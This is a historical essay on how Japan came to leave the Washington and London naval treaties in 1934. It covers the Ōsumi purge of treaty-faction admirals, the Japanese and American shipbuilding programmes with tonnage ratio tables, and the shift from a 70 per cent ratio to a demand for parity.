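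Accounts differ on who wanted Terashima out. Katō Kanji wrote in his diary on 27 September that Prince Fushimi did not agree to the removal but would not stop the minister. Katō had his own grievance against Terashima, who he believed had planted a newspaper story about Katō's coming retirement. Iwamura Seiichi, the Ministry's senior adjutant, wrote in his diary that the vice minister, Fujita Hisanori, had told him Terashima's conduct at a meeting about the rules had so angered the prince that his removal could not be prevented. Ōta thinks Fushimi took the lead. Iwamura's version is probably more reliable, because the prince had summoned Fujita to the same meeting. If it is correct, Fushimi, as chief of the Staff, was already influencing appointments that the new rules still left to the minister.

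### The Ōsumi retirements

Ōsumi was navy minister from December 1931 to May 1932 and again from January 1933 to March 1936, according to Wikipedia's *Ministry of the Navy of Japan*. In his second term he moved a series of officers who had supported the London treaty to the reserve list, which ended their active careers. Historians call this the Ōsumi personnel affair. The dates below come from Ōta and from Watanabe's (渡辺, 2019) study of the treaty faction's decline, *昭和初年における海軍条約派の退潮*.

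| Officer | Last post | Link to the 1930 treaty | Left post | Retired | Time before Japan's notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamanashi Katsunoshin | Supreme Military Council | Vice navy minister | On retirement | 11 March 1933 | 21 months |
| Taniguchi Naomi | Supreme Military Council | Replaced Katō Kanji as chief of the Staff | On retirement | 1 September 1933 | 16 months |
| Sakonji Seizō | Commander of the Sasebo naval base | Chief naval adviser in London | 15 November 1933 | 31 March 1934 | 9 months |
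| Terashima Ken | Commander of the training squadron | Minor: the Ministry's senior adjutant | 3 October 1933 | 31 March 1934 | 9 months |
| Hori Teikichi | Commander of the First Squadron | Head of the Naval Affairs Bureau | November 1933 | 15 December 1934 | 2 weeks |
| Sakano Tsuneyoshi | Head of the navy's publicity office | None direct: naval attaché in Washington | June 1934 | 15 December 1934 | 2 weeks |

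The two studies disagree only about Terashima, whose retirement Ōta puts in April 1934. Watanabe gives the exact day, so the table follows him.

In September 1934 the cabinet decided to give notice. Four of the six men had retired by then. Hori and Sakano retired three months later, so their retirements could not have been early signs of the decision, although histories of the navy usually list them with the others. All six had lost their posts by the end of June 1934, however, before the cabinet decided. But in 1933 it was far from clear that Hori's career was over.

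The treaty was also not the reason in every case. Ōta counts only Yamanashi, Taniguchi, Sakonji and Hori as removed for supporting it. Watanabe would treat even Taniguchi separately, because his fall probably began when he was reprimanded by Tōgō Heihachirō, the aged victor of the 1905 war with Russia, whom the fleet faction used as a figurehead. Terashima was removed because of the regulations. He had also been an unreliable ally of the treaty's supporters. According to Hori's memoir, Terashima drafted a telegram reprimanding him during the London conference.

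Sakano lost his post over a remark to the press. In 1934 newspapers reported that the navy would oppose a cabinet under Ugaki Kazushige, a general whom nationalists detested. Sakano said that the navy stayed out of politics and was not opposed to such a cabinet. Hostile reporters in the Ministry's press club, one of them close to Suetsugu, turned the remark into a scandal. The vice minister, the heads of personnel and naval affairs, and Iwamura all advised Ōsumi to keep Sakano. Ōsumi dismissed him anyway, less than a month after he took the job.

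### Hori's thirteen months without a post

Hori had graduated first in his class from the naval academy in 1904, and many officers expected him to become navy minister. The minister decided promotions and retirements, so as long as Hori stayed in the navy, he was a threat to every officer who had opposed the treaty.

Hori's enemies said that he had shown cowardice in early 1932, when Japanese forces fought the Chinese at Shanghai and he was slow to shell the forts at Woosung. According to Watanabe, they chose this charge instead of attacking him over the treaty because the records of 1930 favoured the Ministry, which had followed procedure while the Staff went back on things it had accepted. Suetsugu also had a personal quarrel with Hori, who had turned down his repeated offers of ships from his own fleet during the landings at Shanghai.

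In November 1933 Ōsumi promoted Hori to vice admiral, took away his squadron and attached him to the Naval General Staff without duties. Most historians have read this as the first step of his retirement, but Watanabe disagrees, with good evidence. The navy's internal guidelines allowed an officer in Hori's position about four months in such a posting before retirement, and Hori stayed for thirteen. Ōsumi himself had been promoted and given a posting without duties in December 1924, and he became vice minister four months later. In July 1934 he sent Hori to Korea for three months as acting commander of a naval station, which would have been a strange assignment for an officer he had already decided to retire. Hori's friends had also tried in 1933 to make him head of operations in the Staff.

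By the autumn of 1934 Hori had fewer protectors. The promotion board of November 1933 had included three treaty-faction commanders: Sakonji, Kobayashi Seizō and Nomura Kichisaburō, who had been Hori's superior at Shanghai. None of them sat on the board that met on 26 October 1934 and decided to retire Hori. Four days later, at an official duck hunt, Ōsumi told Hori of the decision, apologised for being unable to support him to the end, and got so drunk that Katō asked Prince Fushimi to leave. Watanabe concludes that Ōsumi had tried to save Hori but that Katō, by then the senior admiral on active service, had worn Ōsumi down.

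### What an outsider could have seen

A foreign attaché could follow appointments and retirements as they happened, and could learn at least that the Staff's regulations had changed. The government published the new ordinance on 27 September 1933. The next day, the New Zealand Evening Post's *Naval Chief of Staff* (1933) reported in one sentence from Tokyo that the chief of staff would now answer directly to the emperor in peace as well as in war. This was the least useful part of the change, since Katō had already gone directly to the emperor in 1930. Foreigners had less chance of seeing the business rules, which actually transferred power. An English excerpt of the rules survives as cultural.jp's *Court Exh. No. 2982*, an exhibit from the war crimes trial in Tokyo after 1945.

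The retirements were public, but hard to interpret. Admirals could serve until 65, vice admirals until 60 and rear admirals until 56. Takarabe Takeshi, the navy minister who had signed the treaty, left active service in April 1932 because he had turned 65. Okada Keisuke, who had mediated within the navy in 1930, left for the same reason in January 1933. An attaché might have noticed that Yamanashi retired at 55, ten years before the limit and a year after his promotion to full admiral. But the navy regularly retired officers early. The board that ended Hori's career retired fifteen vice admirals and thirteen rear admirals, counting engineers, doctors and ship designers. Edahara Yuriichi, one of the oldest of the vice admirals, was retired almost six years before the age limit. Only two of those twenty-eight officers, Hori and Sakano, appear in the table above.

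An outsider would therefore have learned little from counting early retirements. Listing the officers who had carried the treaty through, in October 1930, and then tracking their careers would have been more useful. Newspapers had printed most of the names. By the end of March 1934 Takarabe and Okada had retired at the age limit, Yamanashi, Taniguchi and Sakonji had retired early, and Hori had no post. The treaty's opponents had fared better. Katō and Suetsugu, the fleet faction's leaders, had also lost their posts in 1930, but Katō was still on the Supreme Military Council, and in November 1933 Suetsugu took command of the Combined Fleet, the navy's main fighting force. An observer could have established this difference from published appointments at least nine months before the notice and about five months before the cabinet's decision.

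Other public appointments suggested that treaty supporters still had influence. Saitō Makoto, who had backed the treaty, was prime minister until July 1934, and Okada succeeded him. Kobayashi and Nomura remained on the Supreme Military Council, where they argued for moderation in June 1934. The American ambassador, Joseph Grew, still reported in 1935 that moderates survived in the navy. An outsider who watched the premiership would have thought the treaty safer in the summer of 1934 than it was, because it was Okada's government that gave notice.

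The reasons for the removals were almost entirely hidden. The navy said Terashima was ill, Hori's critics pointed to Shanghai, and Sakano had apparently blundered with the press. The evidence connecting these cases comes from the diaries of Katō and Iwamura and from Hori's memoir. In August 1933, for example, Takahashi told Katō that the navy had privately decided to remove Taniguchi and Sakonji, weeks before it published anything about Sakonji.

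### A purge or a way of keeping the peace

In the older interpretation, which Ōta attributes to Asada among others, the fleet faction took over the navy and drove out its opponents. The historian Tanaka Hiromi goes further and treats Ōsumi as little more than the puppet of a circle of retired officers around Tōgō. The advance notice to Katō and the choice of victims both support the idea of a purge. Before 1933 nearly all navy ministers had come from the Ministry's senior officers, and the retirements removed the men next in line. Of the six later ministers whose careers Ōta lists, only Yoshida Zengo had risen mainly through the Ministry.

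Ōta thinks Ōsumi was trying to keep order, first by sacrificing the Ministry's men to calm angry younger officers, and then by turning on the fleet faction when it became the greater nuisance. In June 1934 someone leaked the discussions of the Supreme Military Council, and ships' captains signed a joint petition on arms limitation, which Suetsugu forwarded to Fushimi. Ōsumi told a court politician that Fushimi had lost nearly all confidence in Katō and Suetsugu. That November Suetsugu left the Combined Fleet for a shore command. Iwamura, who watched all this from the minister's outer office, instead attributed Ōsumi's conduct to a compulsion to say yes.

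There is little evidence that the navy treated the two factions evenly in 1934. Takahashi, another of Katō's men, succeeded Suetsugu as commander of the Combined Fleet. Watanabe argues that the board balanced Hori's retirement with those of three vice admirals close to Katō, including Edahara, who had also graduated first in his class. But Edahara had been urging the two factions to compromise, and according to a local history, he retired after clashing with the minister over the expansion of naval aviation. Watanabe also doubts that Fushimi rebuked Katō that summer, because all the reports of it trace back to Kobayashi, and Katō's diary doesn't mention it. He dates the final break with Fushimi to early 1936, when Katō's circle tried to replace the prince with Suetsugu.

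The two interpretations can both be true. A weak minister who wanted quiet could have produced a purge by giving way to whichever side made more trouble, which until mid-1934 was the fleet faction. Ōsumi's motive mattered less for predicting what Japan would do than the result of his actions. By April 1934, hardly anyone who had negotiated or defended the London treaty still held a working post in the navy.

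It is less clear whether the removals helped cause the exit. The navy had formally advised against renewal since July 1930, when Yamanashi had only just left the Ministry and Hori was still there, so the removals did not create that position, but they did make it harder to reverse. Ōta argues that they left the Ministry unable to answer the Staff's case for leaving the treaties. Iwamura complained in September 1934 that the navy had got rid of its best men and had nobody left who could look ahead or deal properly with the Foreign Ministry. The fleet faction itself fell in March 1936, when the navy retired most of Katō's remaining allies, along with Kobayashi, after a mutiny in the army. The treaty limits still had nine months to run, but Japan let them lapse.

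## 1931–1934: The Japanese and American building programmes

Foreigners could follow shipbuilding more easily than naval appointments because legislatures voted the money, newspapers printed lists of ships, and the treaties required each power to report the ships it began building. Between 1931 and 1934 Japan adopted two large programmes and the United States adopted two larger ones. Nearly all of these ships were allowed under the treaties, so even an observer with an accurate count would still have had to judge what they showed about each country's intentions.

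### What each country ordered

| Date | Programme | Ships | Tonnage | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1931 | Japan: first replenishment programme | 4 light cruisers, 12 destroyers, 9 submarines, 14 smaller ships | 34,000 in cruisers | ¥247 million |
| June 1933 | United States: recovery-act ships | 2 aircraft carriers, 4 cruisers, 20 destroyers, 4 submarines, 2 gunboats | About 80,000 in carriers and cruisers | $238 million |
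| Planned 1933, adopted 1934 | Japan: second replenishment programme | 2 aircraft carriers, 2 cruisers, 14 destroyers, 6 submarines, 9 smaller ships | 56,600 in carriers, cruisers and destroyers | ¥432 million |
| March 1934 | United States: Vinson–Trammell Act | 102 ships, mostly destroyers and submarines | 149,730 | None voted; estimated cost $380 million |

The Japanese costs and the 1931 ships come from *Imperial Japanese Navy (IJN)*, a reference list of the navy's programmes. For the second programme, the table lists the ships that the naval staff was planning in July 1933, as reported in *Japan's Navy* (New Zealand Press, 1933). A U.S. Naval Institute article (1938) lists the recovery-act ships, and Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* gives the estimate for the 1934 act. Japan's second programme cost less than half as much as the recovery-act ships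 at the 1933 exchange rate of roughly four yen to the dollar, though Japanese shipyards paid lower wages.

Japan's first programme was partly a concession to its navy, which had accepted the London treaty in 1930 on the understanding that the cabinet would pay for ships and aircraft to make up for what the navy lost under the treaty.

The money for the American programme came from the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression jobs law. President Hoover had cut new naval building almost to nothing. Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in March 1933, treated warships as public works, and on 16 June he gave the navy $238 million to build 32 of them. The Vinson–Trammell Act set a policy of building up to the treaty limits but provided no money. A newspaper report of January 1934, *Full Strength*, wrongly described the bill as appropriating $470 million. Roosevelt corrected this kind of mistake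 in his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934), where he wrote that the act was "not a law for the construction of a single additional United States warship".

### Actual tonnage against permitted tonnage

The treaties set ceilings, and each navy was free to stay below them. What mattered to a planner was the ratio between the fleets as they actually stood:

real ratio = legal ratio × (share of its allowance Japan has filled ÷ share of its allowance the United States has filled)

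The two fleets match the treaty ratio if both navies build the same share of their permitted tonnage, but if Japan builds to its limit and the United States does not, Japan's fleet will be larger relative to the American fleet than that ratio allows.

Planners usually counted only under-age ships, those too young for the treaty to allow their replacement. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1966) gives the age limits as generally 20 years for large surface ships, 16 for smaller ones and 13 for submarines. Andrade reproduces the fullest count close to 1930, which a Senate committee published for February 1932. The table leaves out battleships because the London treaty had stopped the three largest navies from starting new ones.

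| Class, under-age ships in service | United States (tons) | Share of US allowance | Japan (tons) | Share of Japanese allowance | Japan as share of US | Treaty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 77,500 | 57% | 61,270 | 76% | 79% | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 72,900 | 41% | 68,400 | 63% | 94% | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 70,500 | 49% | 81,455 | 81% | 116% | 70% |
| Destroyers | 81,450 | 54% | 97,385 | 92% | 120% | 70% |
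| Submarines | 58,220 | 110% | 70,973 | 135% | 122% | 100% |
| Total | 360,570 | 55% | 379,483 | 85% | 105% | 68% |

Excluding battleships, Japan had slightly more modern tonnage than the United States, although the treaties entitled it to about a third less. Both navies exceeded their submarine allowances, which was legal because the London limits did not have to be met until 31 December 1936.

The future ratio also depended on American law. In 1932 the navy secretary told Congress that the navy still needed 73,000 tons of light cruisers, 133,500 of destroyers and 25,630 of submarines to reach the London limits. If Congress had approved nothing more, the United States would have had a modern fleet of 294,070 tons, which is its allowance of 526,200 tons minus these amounts. By early 1934 the recovery-act ships had narrowed the gap to 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines,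 which the Vinson–Trammell Act then authorised. Japan was expected to reach its limit of 367,050 tons by the end of 1936.

| American law as it stood | Modern US tonnage it would produce in the London classes | Share of US allowance | Japan at its limit, as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1932 | 294,070 | 56% | 125% |
| Early 1934, with the recovery-act ships | 391,470 | 74% | 94% |
| After the Vinson–Trammell Act | 526,200 | 100% | 70% |

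These figures assume that the United States would finish the cruisers Congress had already authorised, some of them after 1936. Japan's tonnage is the same in every row, and every row complies with the treaty. As long as the United States neglected its fleet, Japan could expect a ratio far above the 70 per cent its navy had demanded in 1930. The 1934 act would bring the ratio back to 70 per cent. Americans could say that they were only building tonnage the treaty had always allowed them, but a Japanese planner who had counted on 94 per cent would see his navy's relative strength fall by a quarter.

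Japan also had almost no legal way to respond. At the end of 1933, it was 600 tons below its London limit, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own, according to Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982). Japan could replace old ships but could not add to its total. If the Americans kept building, Japan had to accept a relative decline, negotiate a higher limit or leave the treaty. An observer could have learned more from how far each country was below its limit than from how fast either was building.

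The figures depend on which ships count as usable. The 1966 article puts the whole American fleet at the end of 1933, battleships included, at 1,038,660 tons, or 88 per cent of its allowance. But 288 of its 372 ships were over-age, and the under-age ships came to only 708,550 tons, or 60 per cent. Carl Vinson told the House of Representatives that the old ships would be "floating coffins" in battle. His opponents replied that many had years of service left. If they were right, Japan's real advantage was smaller than the under-age figures suggest.

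The American ships arrived slowly. Of the 141 that the Vinson–Trammell Act had authorised by mid-1939, Congress had voted or was about to vote money for 90. The 1938 article argues from this that the United States had not taken part in an arms race, because it would have provided for only 69 per cent of its permitted tonnage by June 1939. This is misleading, because four-fifths of the missing tonnage was replacements for battleships still in service. In cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the modern ships in service, under construction or funded came to 526,238 tons, almost exactly the limit set in 1930. So the United States provided for its full treaty fleet in these classes about two and a half years after the treaty expired.

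The evidence for 1936 is thinner. *The Naval Arms Race Between the World Wars*, an anonymous essay, puts the actual ratio at 10 to 8 but gives no source. Bingham reported from London, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan also kept 15,598 tons of old submarines above its limit that year. Andrade writes that no power invoked the treaty's escalator clause, which let a signatory exceed the limits after notifying the others. The 1938 article contradicts him and counts the same 15,598 tons among the increases that the clause allowed the United States. When Japan gave notice in December 1934, most of the new American ships were unfinished or unfunded, so they threatened the balance Japan could expect later in the decade more than the balance at the time.

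### Three reasons to build to the limit

Building to the limit could be a way of supporting the treaty. The US Navy's General Board argued in October 1930 that the treaty's balance of power would fail unless each navy had the tonnage assigned to it. In 1932 a Senate committee recommended a similar building programme as notice to the world that the United States would maintain the ratios. When Roosevelt signed the 1934 act, he said he hoped the 1935 conference would extend the limits and agree to further reductions.

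A building programme could also be a way of bargaining. In a 1931 study, the US Naval War College advised that the surest way to win reductions was to arrive at a conference with a large programme already authorised and threaten to carry it out. Andrade sees a similar opportunity for Japan. Past conferences had tended to start from existing fleets, so a Japanese delegation with a fleet close in size to the American one could have asked for a matching ratio. The recovery-act ships put that plan at risk.

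A navy could also build to the limit because it meant to leave the treaty and wanted to start the arms race from the strongest position the treaty allowed. All three motives would produce much the same fleet until the end of 1936, and different people in the same navy could hold each of them.

Each government blamed the other. *Naval Building* (Otago Daily Times, 1933) carried a cable from Tokyo, dated 17 June, that described a ¥440 million Japanese plan as a response to American naval plans and called American aircraft carriers a special menace. In August a Japanese navy spokesman called his country's building "essentially a protective measure" (*Naval Programme*, Poverty Bay Herald, 1933). American naval men answered in September that the other powers had been building towards their limits for years and that the United States would still be below its own limit when the new ships were finished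 (*The American Navy*, Otago Daily Times, 1933). The Americans were right about the tonnage, but the Japanese were also right that the new American ships would make Japan relatively weaker.

Britain had a similar quarrel with the United States. The London treaty allowed light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. According to *Naval Dispute*, a newspaper report of December 1933, the naval powers had until then built them at around 7,500 tons, but the Americans now planned to build them at 10,000. The Admiralty expected Japan to respond with larger cruisers, which Britain would then have to match. Britain protested, and when Washington refused to reduce the size, it put two 8,900-ton cruisers in its next programme. Hall traces this sequence through the British cabinet papers. The quarrel had the features of an arms race, yet neither country left the treaty, so competitive building alone was another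 source of false alarms.

### Details that might have shown intent

Japan designed some ships for later conversion. The four light cruisers of the 1931 programme, the *Mogami* class, carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed on a light cruiser. Their designers left room for 8-inch guns. The navy fitted these in 1939–40, making the ships heavy cruisers, a class in which Japan had fallen well short of its demand in 1930. *Taigei*, a submarine supply ship added to the programme in 1932, became an aircraft carrier ten years later. The treaties limited carriers but not supply ships. A diplomat could not have recognised the purpose of these designs by counting ships, though a naval architect with the plans might have.

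The United States also looked for loopholes. Its navy spent several years studying a cruiser with a flight deck, which the London treaty expressly permitted, but lost interest by 1934. The American idea was public and used a right written into the treaty, whereas the Japanese conversions only made sense if the limits ended. Convertible ships are therefore better evidence of a decision to leave than large ones, but they don't prove it, because a navy that expected the other side to abandon the treaty might also have built them as a precaution.

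Japan also built warships too small to count under the treaty. The London limits exempted surface ships of 600 tons or less, and the two programmes included twelve torpedo boats designed to fit under that figure while carrying much of a destroyer's armament. In March 1934 one of them, *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm because it was top-heavy. The accident was known at the time and suggested that the Japanese navy found the limits too restrictive, but a navy that intended to stay in the treaty would have had the same reason to use the exemption.

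Whether a building programme's planned total would exceed the old limits, once the ships were finished and the over-age ones scrapped, is a better test than whether money was voted beyond the end of the treaty. Warships took years to build, so almost any programme begun in 1934 would have continued past 1936, and the American programme was due to run until about 1942. The Rotorua Morning Post (1933) reported that Japan planned to have 31 naval air squadrons by April 1938, fifteen months after the limits were due to lapse, but the treaties did not limit the number of aircraft.

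By that test the American act looks more like commitment. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy* (1934) set the size of the navy at the treaty limits. Section 4 let the president suspend building if a new agreement required it, except for ships already under construction when the act passed. Congress could have repealed either provision, but the treaty limits remained the ceiling in American law until 1938, more than a year after the treaties had expired.

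Activity in the shipyards would not have given a clear early warning of Japan's exit. Japanese spending on warship construction rose from ¥78 million in 1933 to ¥176 million in 1935, but the replacement of old ships could also explain an increase like this. Preparations to build ships larger than the treaty allowed were better evidence of a coming race, but they began too late to predict the exit. Japan's 1937 programme included two battleships of the *Yamato* class, each far above the old 35,000-ton limit, and the navy deepened a dock at Kure to build the first. Secret design work had begun in the autumn of 1934, after the cabinet had decided to give notice that Japan would leave the treaty, and the work on the dock came later still.

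### Whether American building drove Japan out

One explanation is a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe, the other responds, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted a contest. Much of the record from 1933 fits this explanation. Hall writes that Japan ordered ships that year to offset the new American ones. The navy secretary, Claude Swanson, said that the US Navy must be second to none and able to protect all American overseas possessions. The Japanese noticed that a fleet able to defend the Philippines could also attack Japan. According to *Full Strength*, observers in Washington expected the Vinson bill to pass partly because Japan was preparing to demand parity.

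The timing weakens this explanation. The cable about Japan's ¥440 million plan was dated one day after Roosevelt released the money for the American ships, and no naval staff could have prepared a three-year programme in a day. The Japanese may have been reacting to the American proposals, which had been public for some weeks. But Andrade dates the first part of the Japanese programme to January 1933, when Hoover was still president: one carrier, one light cruiser, seven destroyers and six submarines. He says a second announcement, in July, added another carrier, another cruiser and seven more destroyers. Together these match the main ships in the Press's July list, so they were probably two stages of the same programme. If Andrade's dates are right, about half of the supposed reply came before the American programme.

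Japanese opposition to the ratios was older still. Katō Kanji had tried to block the London treaty in 1930, and in July of that year the navy had formally advised against extending it. The next two and a half years are a rough test of the security-dilemma reading, because the United States built very little. In September 1931 Hoover announced that he would sharply slow the current programme and drop the next one. In February 1933 the US navy secretary warned that a proposed budget cut would leave the American fleet at 66 per cent of Japan's strength. If American building had caused the hostility, the hostility should have eased then. Instead, at the end of 1932, Japan proposed ratios of 11 to 8 in battleships and 12 to 10 in heavy cruisers, with equality in several other classes.

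American building could still have affected how many Japanese supported leaving. While the United States stayed far below its limits, the treaty's defenders in Tokyo could argue that it gave Japan near-equality at little cost. The Vinson–Trammell Act weakened that argument, and Hall finds that nationalists used the American programme to stir up public feeling. But the Act also strengthened another of the treaty faction's arguments, that Japan would lose an unrestricted race. *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* reports that Admiral Kobayashi Seizō was still making that case to the American naval attaché in June 1935, while other officers hoped that Congress would not fund the ships.

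## 1933–1934: From a better ratio to parity, and the decision to leave

While the two navies were ordering ships, Japan changed what it wanted from a treaty. In 1930 it had asked for 70 per cent of American strength. By October 1934 it was asking for parity, the right to a navy equal to the American and British ones. This change took place mostly in public, but by then the cabinet had privately decided to give notice whatever the other powers replied.

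### From 70 per cent to a common upper limit

| Date | Who spoke for Japan | What Japan wanted | Share of US strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1929 | Hamaguchi's cabinet | A better ratio in cruisers, destroyers and submarines | 70% |
| End of 1932 | Saitō's government | 8 to 11 in battleships, 10 to 12 in heavy cruisers, equality in several other classes | 73%, 83% and 100% |
| 31 January 1934 | Foreign minister, in the Diet | Doubts about any ratio; no policy decided | None given |
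| 24 October 1934 | Delegates in London | One tonnage ceiling for all, with deep cuts in "offensive" ships | 100%, as a right |

Japan's proposals of 1932 were an intermediate step toward demanding parity. The percentages were higher than in 1930, but an American negotiator could still have answered each with a lower figure.

In August 1933 General Araki Sadao, the war minister, gave the Associated Press an interview that circulated widely in the United States. A cable from New York in the Nelson Evening Mail's *Frank Interview* (1933) reported that Americans took it to mean Japan would bring forward the 1935 conference and denounce both naval treaties. Araki says neither in the passages the newspaper quotes. He complained that Britain had dropped its alliance with Japan in 1922 to please the United States, and he objected to either country forcing on the other a ratio that might "injure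 the national prestige". That left room for a ratio both accepted freely. He also ran the army, not the navy, and he resigned on 22 January 1934, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* on the Far East. Americans who treated the interview as a warning nevertheless turned out to be right.

Nine days after Araki resigned, the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, went further. In a statement to the Diet that Grew cabled to Washington, he said that Japan had not yet decided its policy for the next conference, but "I doubt whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios". He also doubted that an agreement based on ratios would contribute to world peace. His statement was better evidence than Araki's because he was responsible for the treaties and objected to the method of limitation, not to a particular figure. It was still ambiguous, because a minister who wants a better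 ratio may well begin by condemning all ratios, and Hirota had left himself room to seek one.

Reports of a definite claim to equality followed in the spring. The Taranaki Daily News' *Japan's Rights* (1934) reported that Anthony Eden told the House of Commons in late April that he had no official confirmation of them. On 16 July the diplomatic correspondent of London's Daily Herald wrote that Japan would insist on complete parity or denounce the treaties, in a report carried by the Southland Times' *Naval Policy* (1934). Four days later the Imperial Bar Association's *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* (1934) urged the Japanese government to terminate the treaty. The association's lawyers had no part in naval policy, but their appeal is evidence that the demand had spread beyond the navy.

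The government's public position changed on 29 August. According to the Auckland Star (1934), the Foreign Office spokesman said that Japan would take "an entirely new scheme" to London, which would require the powers to end or amend the Washington treaty. Japan would have to give formal notice only if the other powers refused.

The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, also put the case in public, but his clearest statements came after the notice, too late to warn anyone. On 29 January 1935 he told the Upper House that Japan would meet a naval race resolutely even if the nation had to live on rice gruel, according to the Evening Post's *Japan and Naval Race* (1935). In March he told the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones that he wanted a common upper limit on the fighting power of the three navies, set as low as possible (Jones, 1935). Under his proposal, the powers would then abolish or drastically cut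 the ships best suited to attack.

### The "crisis of 1935–36"

Naval officers had been preparing the Japanese public for a confrontation. TIME's *Navies on the Mat*, an account of Okada Keisuke's first interview as prime minister in mid-1934, reports that naval officers spoke passionately of "The 1935 Crisis". Densho's *Article regarding Mineo Osumi*, a Japanese-language newspaper clipping from about 1936, refers to a "crisis of national defense in 1935, 1936".

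The years in the slogan were those of events already scheduled. Japan's withdrawal from the League of Nations would take effect on 27 March 1935, and members of the Diet worried that the League might then demand the return of the Pacific islands that Japan governed on its behalf. The naval conference was due the same year, and the treaty limits would end a year later. Because these dates were already known, the slogan gave observers little new information about when trouble might come, but it did encourage Japanese readers to see a negotiation as a threat to the country.

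The navy also built an organisation to spread the message. Tsuchida's study of its propaganda, 土田, *一九三〇年代における海軍の宣伝と国民的組織整備構想*, finds that the navy envied the army's reservists' association, which gave the army a following all over Japan. The navy set out to turn the existing Navy League into something similar, and supported and guided the League's local branches. Saitō Makoto became the League's president. Because he had backed the London treaty, a foreigner could have mistaken his presence for a sign of moderation and misjudged the League's purpose.

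By the autumn, moderates had begun to sound like their opponents, and an outsider could no longer have worked out an admiral's faction from his speeches. In June, Nomura Kichisaburō had argued for restraint in the Supreme Military Council. On 10 November, in a public lecture in Tokyo on the "emergency" and national defence, he said that a growing country needs enough force to support its policies, that Japan should be the stabilising power in East Asia, and that Britain did not want Japan to do as it liked there (reprinted in 三輪, 2014).

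### The war plan behind the demand

The Japanese navy still planned to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific and then fight one decisive battle. This plan required a fleet 70 per cent as strong as the American one, and parity would have given Japan well more than that. If the two fleets started equal and attacks during the crossing sank three American ships in ten, Japan would have ten ships for every seven American. Under Lanchester's square rule, that would give it about twice the fighting power (100 to 49). The United States would then have had little hope of relieving the Philippines by sea.

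American officers could also object that they had two oceans to defend. If they kept a fifth of an equal fleet in the Atlantic, they would start across the Pacific with eight ships for every ten of Japan's, before any losses on the way. *Naval Talks in London*, a newspaper report of October 1934, describes reconciling one ceiling with different defence needs as the main difficulty for both Western delegations.

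The proposal to cut offensive ships raised a similar problem. The United States argued in a January 1936 statement, which Davis cabled home, that whether a type of ship is offensive depends entirely on how a navy uses it. Japan's submarines, for example, could defend the home islands, but the navy meant to use them against a battle fleet in mid-ocean. A treaty that abolished battleships and aircraft carriers as offensive and kept submarines as defensive would have removed much of the American fleet and left Japan the weapon it planned to use first.

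By 1934 some Japanese planners wanted a free choice of ship types. Even full parity would not have given them this, because the treaties also capped the size of each battleship and submarine. A country that could not match American numbers might do better with a few ships that were each stronger than any American one, especially since American battleships had to be narrow enough for the Panama Canal. The *Yamato* class followed this reasoning. Officers who thought this way would have had a motive to leave even if the United States had conceded parity.

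The broad outline of the war plan was not secret, since officers had campaigned publicly for 70 per cent in 1930, and the submarines and heavy cruisers that Japan fought for in London suggested attacks on a fleet at sea. The navy did keep its operational plans, its July 1930 advice to the emperor and the *Yamato* designs secret. A foreign officer could therefore have worked out why Japan wanted 70 per cent, but would have found it much harder to learn that some Japanese officers no longer wanted a ratio. Official assurances suggested otherwise. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports that on 25 September Hirota hoped smaller ships would replace the old battleships.

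### The decision of September 1934

In the summer of 1934, pressure on the government came mainly from the fleet and the Naval General Staff. The captains' June petition went to Prince Fushimi, whose staff now drafted the navy's proposals on fleet size, so any Japanese position for London would start with him. It is less clear how hard he personally pressed ministers.

The civilians had not yet given way. Grew reported on 14 June that the Foreign Office and the navy disagreed about what to do about the Washington treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* on the naval negotiations, which summarises American diplomatic documents. Okada became prime minister in July, and the disagreement ended two months later.

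The cabinet settled the policy on 7 September. When someone asked Hirota that day about Japan's conditions for ending the treaties, he answered that Japan must end them "no matter how much the powers agree to our proposals". Harada Kumao, secretary to the elder statesman Saionji Kinmochi, recorded the remark in his memoirs. Nine days earlier, Hirota's spokesman had told reporters that whether Japan gave notice depended on how the powers responded.

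The decision could also be dated to July 1930, when the navy formally opposed any extension, or to 19 December 1934, when the Privy Council approved the notice. But a decision to leave is settled when no offer from the other side would change it. In June two ministries were still arguing, so the navy's old position had not yet become the government's. The Privy Council could have refused in December, as it had threatened to do with the London treaty in 1930, but this time the cabinet and the navy wanted the same thing. The September date also has independent support from Fred Rogers, the American naval attaché in Tokyo, who, according to the World War II Multimedia Database, reported on 7 September itself that Japan would demand equality and denounce the treaty before the end of the year.

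Hirota may have exaggerated for a domestic audience, and he sounded more hopeful to foreign diplomats that month, but the government's later conduct fits his private remark better. Its delegates never offered to withhold notice in return for a particular concession that the other powers might have accepted. TIME's *International Words of Warning* quotes the Foreign Office spokesman, Amau Eiji, after the American delegate had defended the treaties: "No Japanese government could last one day" if it compromised on the decision. Amau had reason to make the policy sound immovable, but after the navy's campaign he was probably describing a real danger for the cabinet.

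### The London talks and the problem of principle

Japan's chief naval delegate, Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, announced that Japan intended to denounce the treaty while he was crossing the United States on his way to London. The New York Times printed this on 11 October. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, reported in *The Chairman of the American Delegation to the Preliminary Naval Conversations (Davis)* that Japan's ambassador in London, Matsudaira Tsuneo, had privately asked the British not to take Yamamoto too literally. On 29 October Matsudaira told Davis that Japan would definitely give notice before the end of the year.

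Yamamoto and Matsudaira presented the common upper limit to the Americans on 24 October. According to The Dominion's *London Naval Talks* (1934), they made their proposals orally rather than in a single document. This made it easier to adjust the details, but they held to the principle that no power should have a lower ceiling than another.

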